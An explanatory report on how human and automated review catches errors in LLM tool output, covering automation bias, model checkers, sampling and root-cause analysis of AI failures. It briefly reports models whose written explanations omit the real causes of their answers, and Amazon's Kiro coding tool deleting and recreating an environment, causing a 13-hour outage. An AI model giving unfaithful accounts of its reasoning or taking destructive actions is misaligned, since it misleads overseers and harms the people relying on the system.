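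The results are weak partly because nurses rarely carry out the check as the rules require. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of them, but nurses did one for only 1% and a primed check for 92.5%. Among the doses that required a check, the error rate was 72 per 100 with a double check and 71 per 100 without. Where the check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for an optional check, perhaps because they felt unsure, and a colleague may look harder when asked a real question. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes.

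Nurses have sensible reasons for treating the double check as a formality. Time is short, a second nurse may be hard to find, and most doses are correct. One nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Even in a simulation designed to test drug safety, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of only one of the seven steps of a double check.

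The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* defends independent double checks if hospitals use them selectively, and argues that the 2019 review mainly revealed a lack of good studies. The Sydney figures partly support that defence. They are evidence against compulsory primed checks, but nurses did too few independent checks for anyone to measure their effect.

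### When the better producer ends up worse

The errors that reach a customer or patient are those left after checking. The residual error rate is

raw error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate can matter more than the raw rate. In this invented example, the same reviewer checks work by an LLM tool and by people:

| Producer | Raw error rate | Errors caught | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
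| LLM tool | 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| People | 3% | 70% | 0.9% |

The tool makes a third fewer errors than the people do, but its work reaches the customer with a third more errors than theirs. The reviewer would have to catch 55% of the tool's errors for its finished work to match theirs.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of a language model's errors than of a colleague's. The model's text seldom shows doubt, and reviewers may know where a colleague tends to go wrong but not where a new model does. But no experiment described below had the same reviewers look for the same errors in both kinds of work, so nobody yet knows how large the difference is.

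### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to follow the system's advice when it is wrong. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

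Training in AI does not remove automation bias. In the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

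The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. If these averages cover all six cases, as the design suggests, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about twice the overall difference.

Part of that loss may come from a lack of help rather than from bias, because the comparison group had correct advice. A trial needs a third group with no advice to separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* mentions a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. So at least some of the harm comes from the bad advice itself.

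Experience partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nobody has directly tested whether fluent text strengthens the bias toward accepting suggestions.

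Doctors also miss errors in text they are supposed to edit. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 family doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, which implies a detection rate of roughly 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

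Review of AI drafts can still work. *For the record*, a review of research on speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of nearly nine-tenths. The reviewer may remember the conversation and can notice when a word doesn't fit. *For the record* adds that omissions may be harder to spot, as they are in human work.

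Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. They missed them because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, or misread evidence that did reveal it. Their activity looked like supervision, which is a reason to measure review by the errors it finds rather than the time people spend on it.

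Reviewers can do better when they see how reliable an AI's advice is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average of ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, but the benefit could be small, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

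### Rare errors are easier to miss

In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in the work of a good tool. Half the items were faulty in the diagnosis trials, 30% in the main part of the mammogram study and 22% among the draft replies. In everyday use, the figure might be 2%. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in visual search and other tasks.

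Reviewers who get used to seeing correct work catch a smaller share of errors, which reduces the benefit of a better tool. Suppose a tool has an error rate of 5% and its reviewer catches 70% of the errors, which leaves a residual error rate of 1.5%. A new version makes half as many errors, but the reviewer now catches only 40% of them. The residual error rate is 2.5% × 0.6, which is still 1.5%.

Adding reviewers may not solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low proportion of errors tend to develop the same bias, so they miss the same errors. An organisation can mix in items with known errors and give reviewers feedback on them. Reviewers then see errors more often, though the tool's real error rate is unchanged. The share of planted errors they find is an estimate of their detection rate.

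### The burden of verification

Checking takes time, and some claims take much longer to check than others. Suppose an LLM tool writes a memo with 20 factual claims in two minutes, while a person would have needed an hour. If it takes two minutes to check each claim against its source, the checked memo takes 42 minutes, which saves 18 minutes. If each claim takes four minutes, the total is 82 minutes, and it would have been quicker to write the memo by hand.

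A reviewer under time pressure will probably check less thoroughly rather than give up the time saved by using AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to corroborate, so reviewers may be most likely to skip checking the claims that need it most.

Correcting AI output can take up much of the time it saves. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (January 2026) reported on a study by the software company Workday in which most people said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week. Nearly 40% of the saved time went on rewriting, fact-checking and correcting errors, so somebody who saved five hours kept about three. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that AI-drafted replies often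 created more editing than they saved because they ran too long, skipped follow-up questions or included irrelevant and inaccurate details.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. The second system probably gave better signals about which of its answers were doubtful, so people spent less time reviewing correct ones.

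Long hours of checking can also lead the best reviewers to quit. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that if expert reviewers resign, more junior staff may replace them, and may trust the AI's work more readily and approve it quickly.

### How the Sullivan & Cromwell filing passed review

The law firm in the April 2026 filing already had most of the rules that a consultant would recommend. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote to the judge, set them out in the letter reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm*:

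- Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had done so.
- The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and warned specifically of invented cases and inaccurate quotations.
- The office manual required them to check every answer and citation from an AI program independently.
- A separate policy, which applied to all filings, covered the review of legal citations.

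Dietderich wrote that the lawyers who prepared the motion had not followed the AI policies. The citation review, a second and more general safeguard, missed the manual errors as well as the AI's false citations. This makes it hard to blame the failure on anything special about AI text, since Panko's detection rates suggest that a review would miss some ordinary errors too.

Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the errors. They were well placed to check the motion because they had not written it, had no reason to hope it was right, and had to look up its authorities to answer them. Boies Schiller had itself been caught with AI errors in a filing the year before, which may have made its lawyers more alert.

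Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed every other filing in the case. It found no more AI errors, but it found clerical errors and the confused citation of section 1517(d). Those filings had presumably also gone through the normal process, so the firm found errors in a second, more careful review that it had missed in the first.

None of this gives a detection rate for the firm's citation review. The roughly 40 corrections include only errors that the review missed, and nobody outside the firm knows how many it caught in this motion or in others. A firm could end up sending a judge an embarrassing letter whether its review catches 95% of errors or 20%. It could estimate its detection rate by planting a few false citations in drafts and counting how many its reviewers find.

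Warning people about a model's errors does not guarantee that they will check its work more carefully. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students more likely to verify the summaries but had no significant effect on how they checked the maths.

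### Which check catches which error

When a review misses an error, the remedy depends on why. A tired reviewer may need help, but a reviewer who can't tell by reading whether a case is real or invented needs a database to look it up in.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Those each reviewer has a fair chance of seeing | Those that are hard for everybody |
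| Senior sign-off | Poor judgement, implausible conclusions | Plausible details that nobody looks up |
| Independent re-doing | Omissions, misreadings, fabrications | Those that both workers make |
| A second model | Contradictions, faulty arithmetic, some misquotations | Those that both models make |
| Repeated sampling | Those that change from run to run | Those that recur in every run |
| Mechanical checks | Anything the test covers, such as a citation that doesn't exist | Anything outside the test, such as a real case cited for the wrong point |

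Additional reviewers help most when they work separately. Reviewers who see each other's conclusions are primed by them, and may also relax because somebody else is checking. Zhao and colleagues mention that nurses shift responsibility to each other in this way, and that junior nurses are reluctant to question a senior colleague's preparation.

Senior sign-off, which Amazon reportedly requires for some code written with AI, adds knowledge and authority. A senior lawyer may see that a correctly cited argument won't persuade the court, but seniority doesn't help them tell whether a plausible-sounding case exists. Panko cites a 1993 experiment in which people with more spreadsheet experience inspected faster but found no more errors. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. Sign-off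 also leaves the checking to the people with the least time, and an LLM tool can give them more to read.

Independent re-doing applies double extraction to other kinds of work. Two people do the same task separately and then compare results. This is the best general method for catching omissions, because the second version may contain what the first left out. The reviewer then only has to notice a difference between two texts, rather than a gap in one. Checking this way takes as much work as the original task, so organisations usually reserve it for short, high-stakes items such as the dose of a dangerous drug or the main figures in a contract.

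If a tool wrote the first version, a person can write the second. Having a person redo every document would remove the reason for buying the tool, but redoing one in 20 takes much less work and also shows what the ordinary reviewers are missing.

### Using a model as the checker

A second model costs little and can read everything, but models differ enormously as checkers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly altered number to a reversed conclusion. These are some of the results for astrophysics, with models from the first half of 2026:

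| Checker | All errors found | Misrepresented citations found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 61% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 18% |
| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 71% | 47% |

Detailed instructions tripled Gemini's detection rate but did not improve GPT-5.5's. Other research also suggests that weak checkers need to be told to check. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found only a small fraction of 145 planted errors, and adding one sentence that told them to verify the paper roughly doubled the number they found.

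Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors for four of the five checkers in the table to catch, because a model can't tell from the paper alone whether a cited source supports a claim. Skepthical does better because it has to download and read the cited papers. But on the machine-learning papers, it found 53% of the false citations, while three other systems found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already knew that literature better. An internal report or a customer's file is more like the astrophysics papers, because a model can't have learned its contents in training.

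No human reviewers looked for the same errors, so the study can't show whether these systems are better than people. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than the ones scientists make. The results show that someone who buys an AI check could get one that catches an eighth of the errors or one that catches nearly three-quarters.

Earlier claims can prime a model checker too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier check could change a model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence itself. The simplest precaution is to give the second model the work and the sources without the first model's verdict. But the same study found that suppressing the influence of earlier claims also removed some helpful corrections. Withholding the first verdict also won't help if both models would make the same mistake independently, as models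 often do.

A checker that may edit the text can add errors. *Which LLM is the best proofreader?* (2026), a test of 110 model variants by the software company Revise, therefore counts bad corrections separately from errors left uncorrected. A checker can also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker flags 70% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 63 claims, of which 14 are wrong and 49 are correct. Reviewing 63 claims is much easier than reviewing 1,000, but a person who finds that most flags are false may start to dismiss them.

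### Asking again

Repeated sampling means giving the same task to the same model several times and comparing the answers. It can expose a fabrication, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person. Taking the majority answer helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose there is a single tempting wrong answer and the attempts are independent:

| Chance that one attempt is wrong | Chance that the majority of three is wrong |
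|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 84% |

Taking the majority vote among several answers removes many occasional errors but makes frequent ones more common. It also hides disagreement between the answers, which is a sign of possible error. An organisation with time for human review can instead have a person check every item on which the answers differ.

### Looking things up and running tests

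Mechanical checks use a fixed rule to compare the work with something outside it. Software can look up every citation in a legal database, add up a column of figures, confirm that a date exists or run a program against a set of tests. Fatigue and confident prose don't affect these checks, and they are as good at finding one error in 10,000 items as one in ten. They are clearly the best choice for catching fabricated references, because a database can usually show whether a reference exists.

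Automatic checks catch only the kinds of errors they were programmed to detect. In the Sullivan & Cromwell incident, a lookup would have caught the invented case, and comparing the quotations with the Bankruptcy Code would have caught the misquoted provisions. Neither check would have caught the confusion of section 1517(d) with Rule 6004(h), because both exist. Someone who knew bankruptcy law would have needed to notice that the citation didn't support the point. Similarly, the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the automatic checks, which made participants more inclined to accept the code.

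Some checks combine fixed rules with a model's judgement. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions with and without tools, which included the ability to run code. On the astrophysics papers, it found 79% of the numerical errors without the tools and 91% with them. The model still had to decide which numbers to test and write the calculation, but the computer did the arithmetic.

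If software first removes the errors that a rule can detect, reviewers can spend their time on meaning, judgement and omissions. But they need to know what the software tested, or they may take "citations checked" to mean that each cited case supports the argument.

### Sampling finished work

Review is meant to catch errors before anybody relies on the work, while sampling measures how many errors get through. A company that samples 300 of its 10,000 monthly invoices has done nothing to correct errors in the other 9,700. An opinion article on the legal website Mondaq notes that a later audit can reveal systemic problems but may come too late to undo a particular harm.

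Estimating the residual error rate requires drawing items at random from the finished work, after all the usual checks, and comparing each one with its source. Random selection matters because staff might otherwise pick the easy items or the ones they already suspect.

If the sample contains no errors, a short calculation called the rule of three gives an upper limit for the error rate. When the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

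(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and with 95% confidence the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

| Items checked without finding an error | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a sample of 300 invoices contains no errors, the full set of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 wrong ones. For a sample of n invoices, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n if the sample contains no errors, 4.7 ÷ n if it contains one, and 6.3 ÷ n if it contains two.

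The rule assumes that the person checking the sample finds every error. If the error rate is p and the checker finds a fraction d of errors, the chance of finding an error in an item is p × d, and the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). If a checker who finds 60% of errors finds none in a sample of 300, the limit is 1.7% rather than 1%. This is a reason to check a small sample carefully rather than a large one quickly.

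### Why an update voids the result

A sample measures the error rate only of the process that produced it. If a company checks 100 items a month for three months and finds no errors, it can combine them into a sample of 300 only if the tool stayed the same. When the vendor replaces the model, the company has no sample for the new one. The update may reduce errors on average but introduce a new kind of error on this company's invoices, such as reading the day of a date as the month. The same applies when the standing instructions, the search software or the type of document changes.

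Companies therefore need to record the model version with every sampled item and ask vendors to announce changes in advance. They can also keep a fixed set of past items with known answers and test each new version on them before anyone uses it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which automatic tests help decide whether a new version of an LLM application is ready for release.

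Passing such tests isn't enough to restore the old error limit. Two people independently judged 60 of that system's test cases and agreed with the automatic gate on 67% and 63% of them. Corrected for chance agreement, the κ values were only 0.17 and 0. The two people didn't agree closely with each other either (κ = 0.36), so some of the cases were probably open to interpretation. A fixed test set also can't contain kinds of error that nobody has seen yet. After an update, the company has to draw a new random sample from real work, and it needs another 300 items without an error to get back to a limit of 1%.

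## Root-cause analysis: what it can find when a model made the error

A fresh sample tells a company how many errors get through after an update, but not why they occur. Hospitals, airlines and software companies look for the reasons by investigating errors one at a time. Root-cause analysis is a structured inquiry into the conditions that led to an error, meant to prevent its return. The name covers many techniques, but a typical inquiry has four steps:

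1. Build a timeline of what happened from records and interviews.
2. List the contributing factors, such as a broken machine, an unclear rule or a shortage of staff.
3. Ask why each factor was present, and keep asking until the answer is something the organisation can change.
4. Choose corrective actions, give each one an owner and check later whether it worked.

In aviation, professional investigators do root-cause analysis, using recorders that preserve the last part of a flight. Hospitals usually rely on local staff working to a deadline. Software companies write up their findings in a post-mortem, and Amazon says it has used its own version, called Correction of Error, for more than two decades.

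The best-known method for the third step is Toyota's "5 whys". Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, applies it to a case in which a patient received another patient's medicine. Nobody had checked the patient's wristband, because it was missing. It was missing because the ward's wristband printer was broken, the printer was broken because a label had jammed, and the label had jammed because the printer was badly designed.

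For the fourth step, investigators can rank corrective actions by how likely they are to work and to last. The scale below comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the examples come from Australian hospitals.

| Strength | What the action changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Equipment or software, so that safety depends less on what people do | Records software that lets only doctors above a certain rank alter the criteria for an emergency call |
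| Medium | Policies, guidelines or standard practice | A review of how staff run their safety meetings |
| Weak | People's knowledge or behaviour | Sharing the lessons with the department |

### One cause and a poster

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye. Two lenses had been in the operating room, one of them brought by an assistant. The hospital responded with a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double-checking and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, another surgeon there chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

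Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with root-cause analysis as hospitals use it, starting with its name, which suggests that each accident has a single root. A single chain leaves out much of Card's wristband case, whose full diagram contains more than 75 causes and contributing factors along 30 pathways. A second team could reasonably start from the two patients with similar names in one room, trace the problem through a norovirus outbreak among the nurses, and end with a workplace culture of "just get the job done". Card also sees no reason to assume that the deepest cause is the best one to fix. If nurses could not give a medicine without checking the wristband, the same accident would be impossible whatever was wrong with the printer.

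The remedies are also weak. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) examined 300 Australian investigations of the most serious incidents from 2022 and 2023. They rated 43% of the recommendations weak and 51% medium, which leaves about 6% strong. A review of other research, *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, also puts the strong share below 7%. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that only 45% to 70% of recommendations are carried out. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US health agency, reports that few data support the method's effectiveness.

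Defenders of root-cause analysis blame poor follow-up for its failures. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017) calls the method probably the most important learning tool a hospital has, but says hospitals have trouble doing it properly and acting on the results. It cites a study of US veterans' hospitals in which staff never carried out 30% of the corrective actions and only partly carried out another 25%. In its best example of a strong action, hospitals eventually stopped keeping vials of concentrated potassium chloride on the wards, after patients died when nurses gave it to them by mistake.

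The defenders are right that an inquiry can't prevent anything if nobody acts on it, but better follow-up would not resolve Card's objection that two competent teams can investigate the same accident and identify different causes. Peerally and colleagues would also keep the method. They recommend using professional investigators and studying many incidents together, which would make it easier to tell a recurring cause from a one-off.

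Root-cause analysis can work on a language model's errors only if investigators can reproduce the error and identify a cause, and someone can remove that cause.

### Replaying the error

A company can come close to recreating the situation in which an LLM tool made an error if it has kept the complete input: the request, the standing instructions, any documents the tool retrieved, the model version and the settings. It can submit the same input again as often as it likes and change one part at a time. A hospital can't do this with a nurse, because it can't return her to the same moment on the ward with no memory of what happened next.

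One replay proves little, because the same input can produce different outputs. Even when the developer turns off random sampling, small rounding differences on the servers can change which token the model picks when two score almost the same. Investigators therefore have to compare error rates rather than single runs. As calculated earlier, about 60 runs per condition are enough to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 10%.

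Suppose a tool reads the date 03/04/2026 on a British invoice as 4 March instead of 3 April. The company runs the invoice through the tool again, 60 times unchanged and 60 times with each of three changes. The figures are invented.

| Change | Runs with the error, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Month written as a word on the invoice | 0 |
| American example removed from the standing instructions | 3 |
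| Newer version of the model | 22 |

The ambiguous date is a cause, but the company can't control how its suppliers write dates. It can delete the American example from its instructions, which removes most of the errors. The newer model isn't worth paying for, because the difference between 22 and 24 is well within chance.

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause if another cause is enough to produce the same error. If the invoice also carried an American address, and either the address or the example was enough to mislead the model, removing the example alone would make little difference. Investigators would have to remove both. Rare errors are even harder to investigate because, by the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 replays to be fairly sure of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

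Replay can also become impossible over time. The vendor may withdraw the model version, and a replay on its successor is evidence only about the successor. If the tool searched the web or changed a database, the investigators also need a copy of the web pages or database as they were at the time.

### Asking the model why

The quickest way to investigate is to ask the model why it made the error. It will usually give a fluent and plausible answer, but it produces that answer in the same way as any other text. In a new session, it has at most the words of the earlier exchange and no record of the computation behind them. Much like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, it explains a result without access to what caused it.

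Several experiments have compared models' explanations with the known causes of their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

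*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, compared a model's explanation with its actual computation. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

These models are at least one generation old, so the percentages won't apply to current ones. A model's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. If the invoice tool cites the American example as the cause, the company can remove the example and count the errors. It should not end the inquiry because of the explanation alone, and it should disregard any apology or promise to be more careful, because the exchange does not change the model's parameters.

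### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent may take dozens of actions before it fails, so investigators first have to find the action that mattered. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) approaches this by sorting failures into types. The researchers collected 1,642 records of runs by groups of agents, and their classification, MAST, has 14 types of failure, such as repeating a step, stopping too early and failing to check the result. When they changed the design of a system but kept the same model, task success rose by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. The people who assemble a system can therefore remove some causes of failure without changing the model.

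Locating the error in a particular run takes more than knowing the common types. To study this problem, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Language models then read the same logs and tried to identify the agent and step responsible.

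The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at identifying the step where the error occurred, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. Accuracy on the step fell to almost zero for the longest logs, those of 93 steps or more. The models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were therefore of little use for explaining a single failure. They did better when many failures were analyzed together. In a system of five agents, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This supports the advice that hospitals study incidents together.

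Part of the difficulty was that the logs showed what each agent had written but not what it had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for 220 failed runs by three systems.

| What the investigating model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

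Complete records nearly doubled accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred, so an organisation that saves only its tool's outputs discards much of the evidence. Replay added only three points, perhaps because the investigating model had to choose which steps to rerun and could test only the possible causes it had thought of.

The two datasets also differ on which step to blame. Suppose one agent invents a figure at step 3 and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 5. Zhang and colleagues would blame step 3, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame step 5, because until then the run could still have recovered. Anyone investigating the Sullivan & Cromwell motion would face the same choice between the tool that invented a case and the citation review that missed it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues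 that many failures have several defensible explanations. In *MAESTRO* (2026), different models disagreed about the cause of the same failure, which is the complaint Card made about hospital teams.

One way to avoid the disagreement is to create the failures deliberately. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed, so they knew the cause of every failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because methods had become nearly perfect at finding the error in them.

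High scores on such data can be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game for 30 steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the inserted error in 56% to 59% of them. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a simple rule that ignored what the text said found the error in 99.7% of runs. The researchers also trained models on these runs, and those models scored almost 100%. When the researchers added reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9.

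Failures that arise naturally contain no such clue. On 55 natural failures from another dataset, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first wrong step 54.5% of the time. That is accurate enough to suggest where a human investigator should look first, but not to establish where the failure began. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter view that blaming an earlier event requires rerunning the task without it.

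### Amazon's outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. In one, customers could not complete purchases or see prices for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty software deployment. The incidents led to two conflicting accounts of AI's role.

The first account comes from an internal briefing note for a meeting of Amazon engineers, reported in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of its features. It included new uses of generative AI that lacked established safeguards among the contributing factors, and said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg,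 2026) adds that, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the note, the reference to AI was removed before the meeting.

The second account is from Amazon, which said publicly that only one of the incidents under review involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far, and says the cause was unrelated to AI. It also denies introducing new approval rules. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that the company said junior engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

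Both accounts of AI's role could be true, because the note described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's denial concerns a few outages in one week. The conflicting accounts of sign-off are harder to reconcile. The note may have announced a rule that never took effect, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

Amazon's claim that the cause was unrelated to AI depends on treating one event as the only cause. By Amazon's own account, the outage might not have happened if the wiki had been current, if the tool had not relied on it, if the engineer had checked the advice, or if the system had contained the damage. Each of these failures suggests a different remedy. The ratings below use the hospital scale and are approximate.

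| Suspected cause | Remedy it implies | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes lack safeguards | Approval by a senior engineer | Medium |
| The wiki page was out of date | Software that keeps old pages out of the tool's search | Strong |
| The engineer trusted the advice | Training or new guidance | Weak |
| One error could affect the whole site | Release to a small part of the site first, with automatic reversal | Strong |

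Sign-off would have helped only if the senior engineer knew that the advice was wrong. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, though guidance on its own is one of the weaker remedies. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, which also draws on internal documents, describes a broader response that adds "controlled friction" to software changes in about 335 critical retail systems.

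Replaying the question could show how much the tool contributed to the error. Amazon could ask the tool the engineer's question 60 times with the old wiki page and 60 times with a corrected one. It could also give the old page to engineers who had no AI tool. If they made the same error as often as the tool did, the page would be the main problem. If they noticed the page's date and looked elsewhere, the tool would have removed a warning that people normally use.

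In December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business lost access to a tool for tracking their costs. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Narrower permissions are the right remedy, because they would prevent a repeat whether a person or a tool made the changes. But the use of an AI tool may still have mattered, because an engineer with the same permissions might have been much less likely to delete the environment.

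### Causes that a customer cannot see

Amazon could investigate its own wiki and permissions, but a company that rents a model cannot inspect the developer's servers, where some errors begin. Anthropic described three such faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025 after users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse.

The first fault began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second fault, which began on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so the answer to an English question could contain a few Thai or Chinese characters. The third arose when new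 code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for the chips, which sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable token.

A customer who investigated a bad answer during those weeks would have found the same model name, instructions and documents as before. If the customer reran the request, it might have gone to a different server and produced a correct answer. The customer could easily have concluded that the error was random, or wrongly blamed the instructions.

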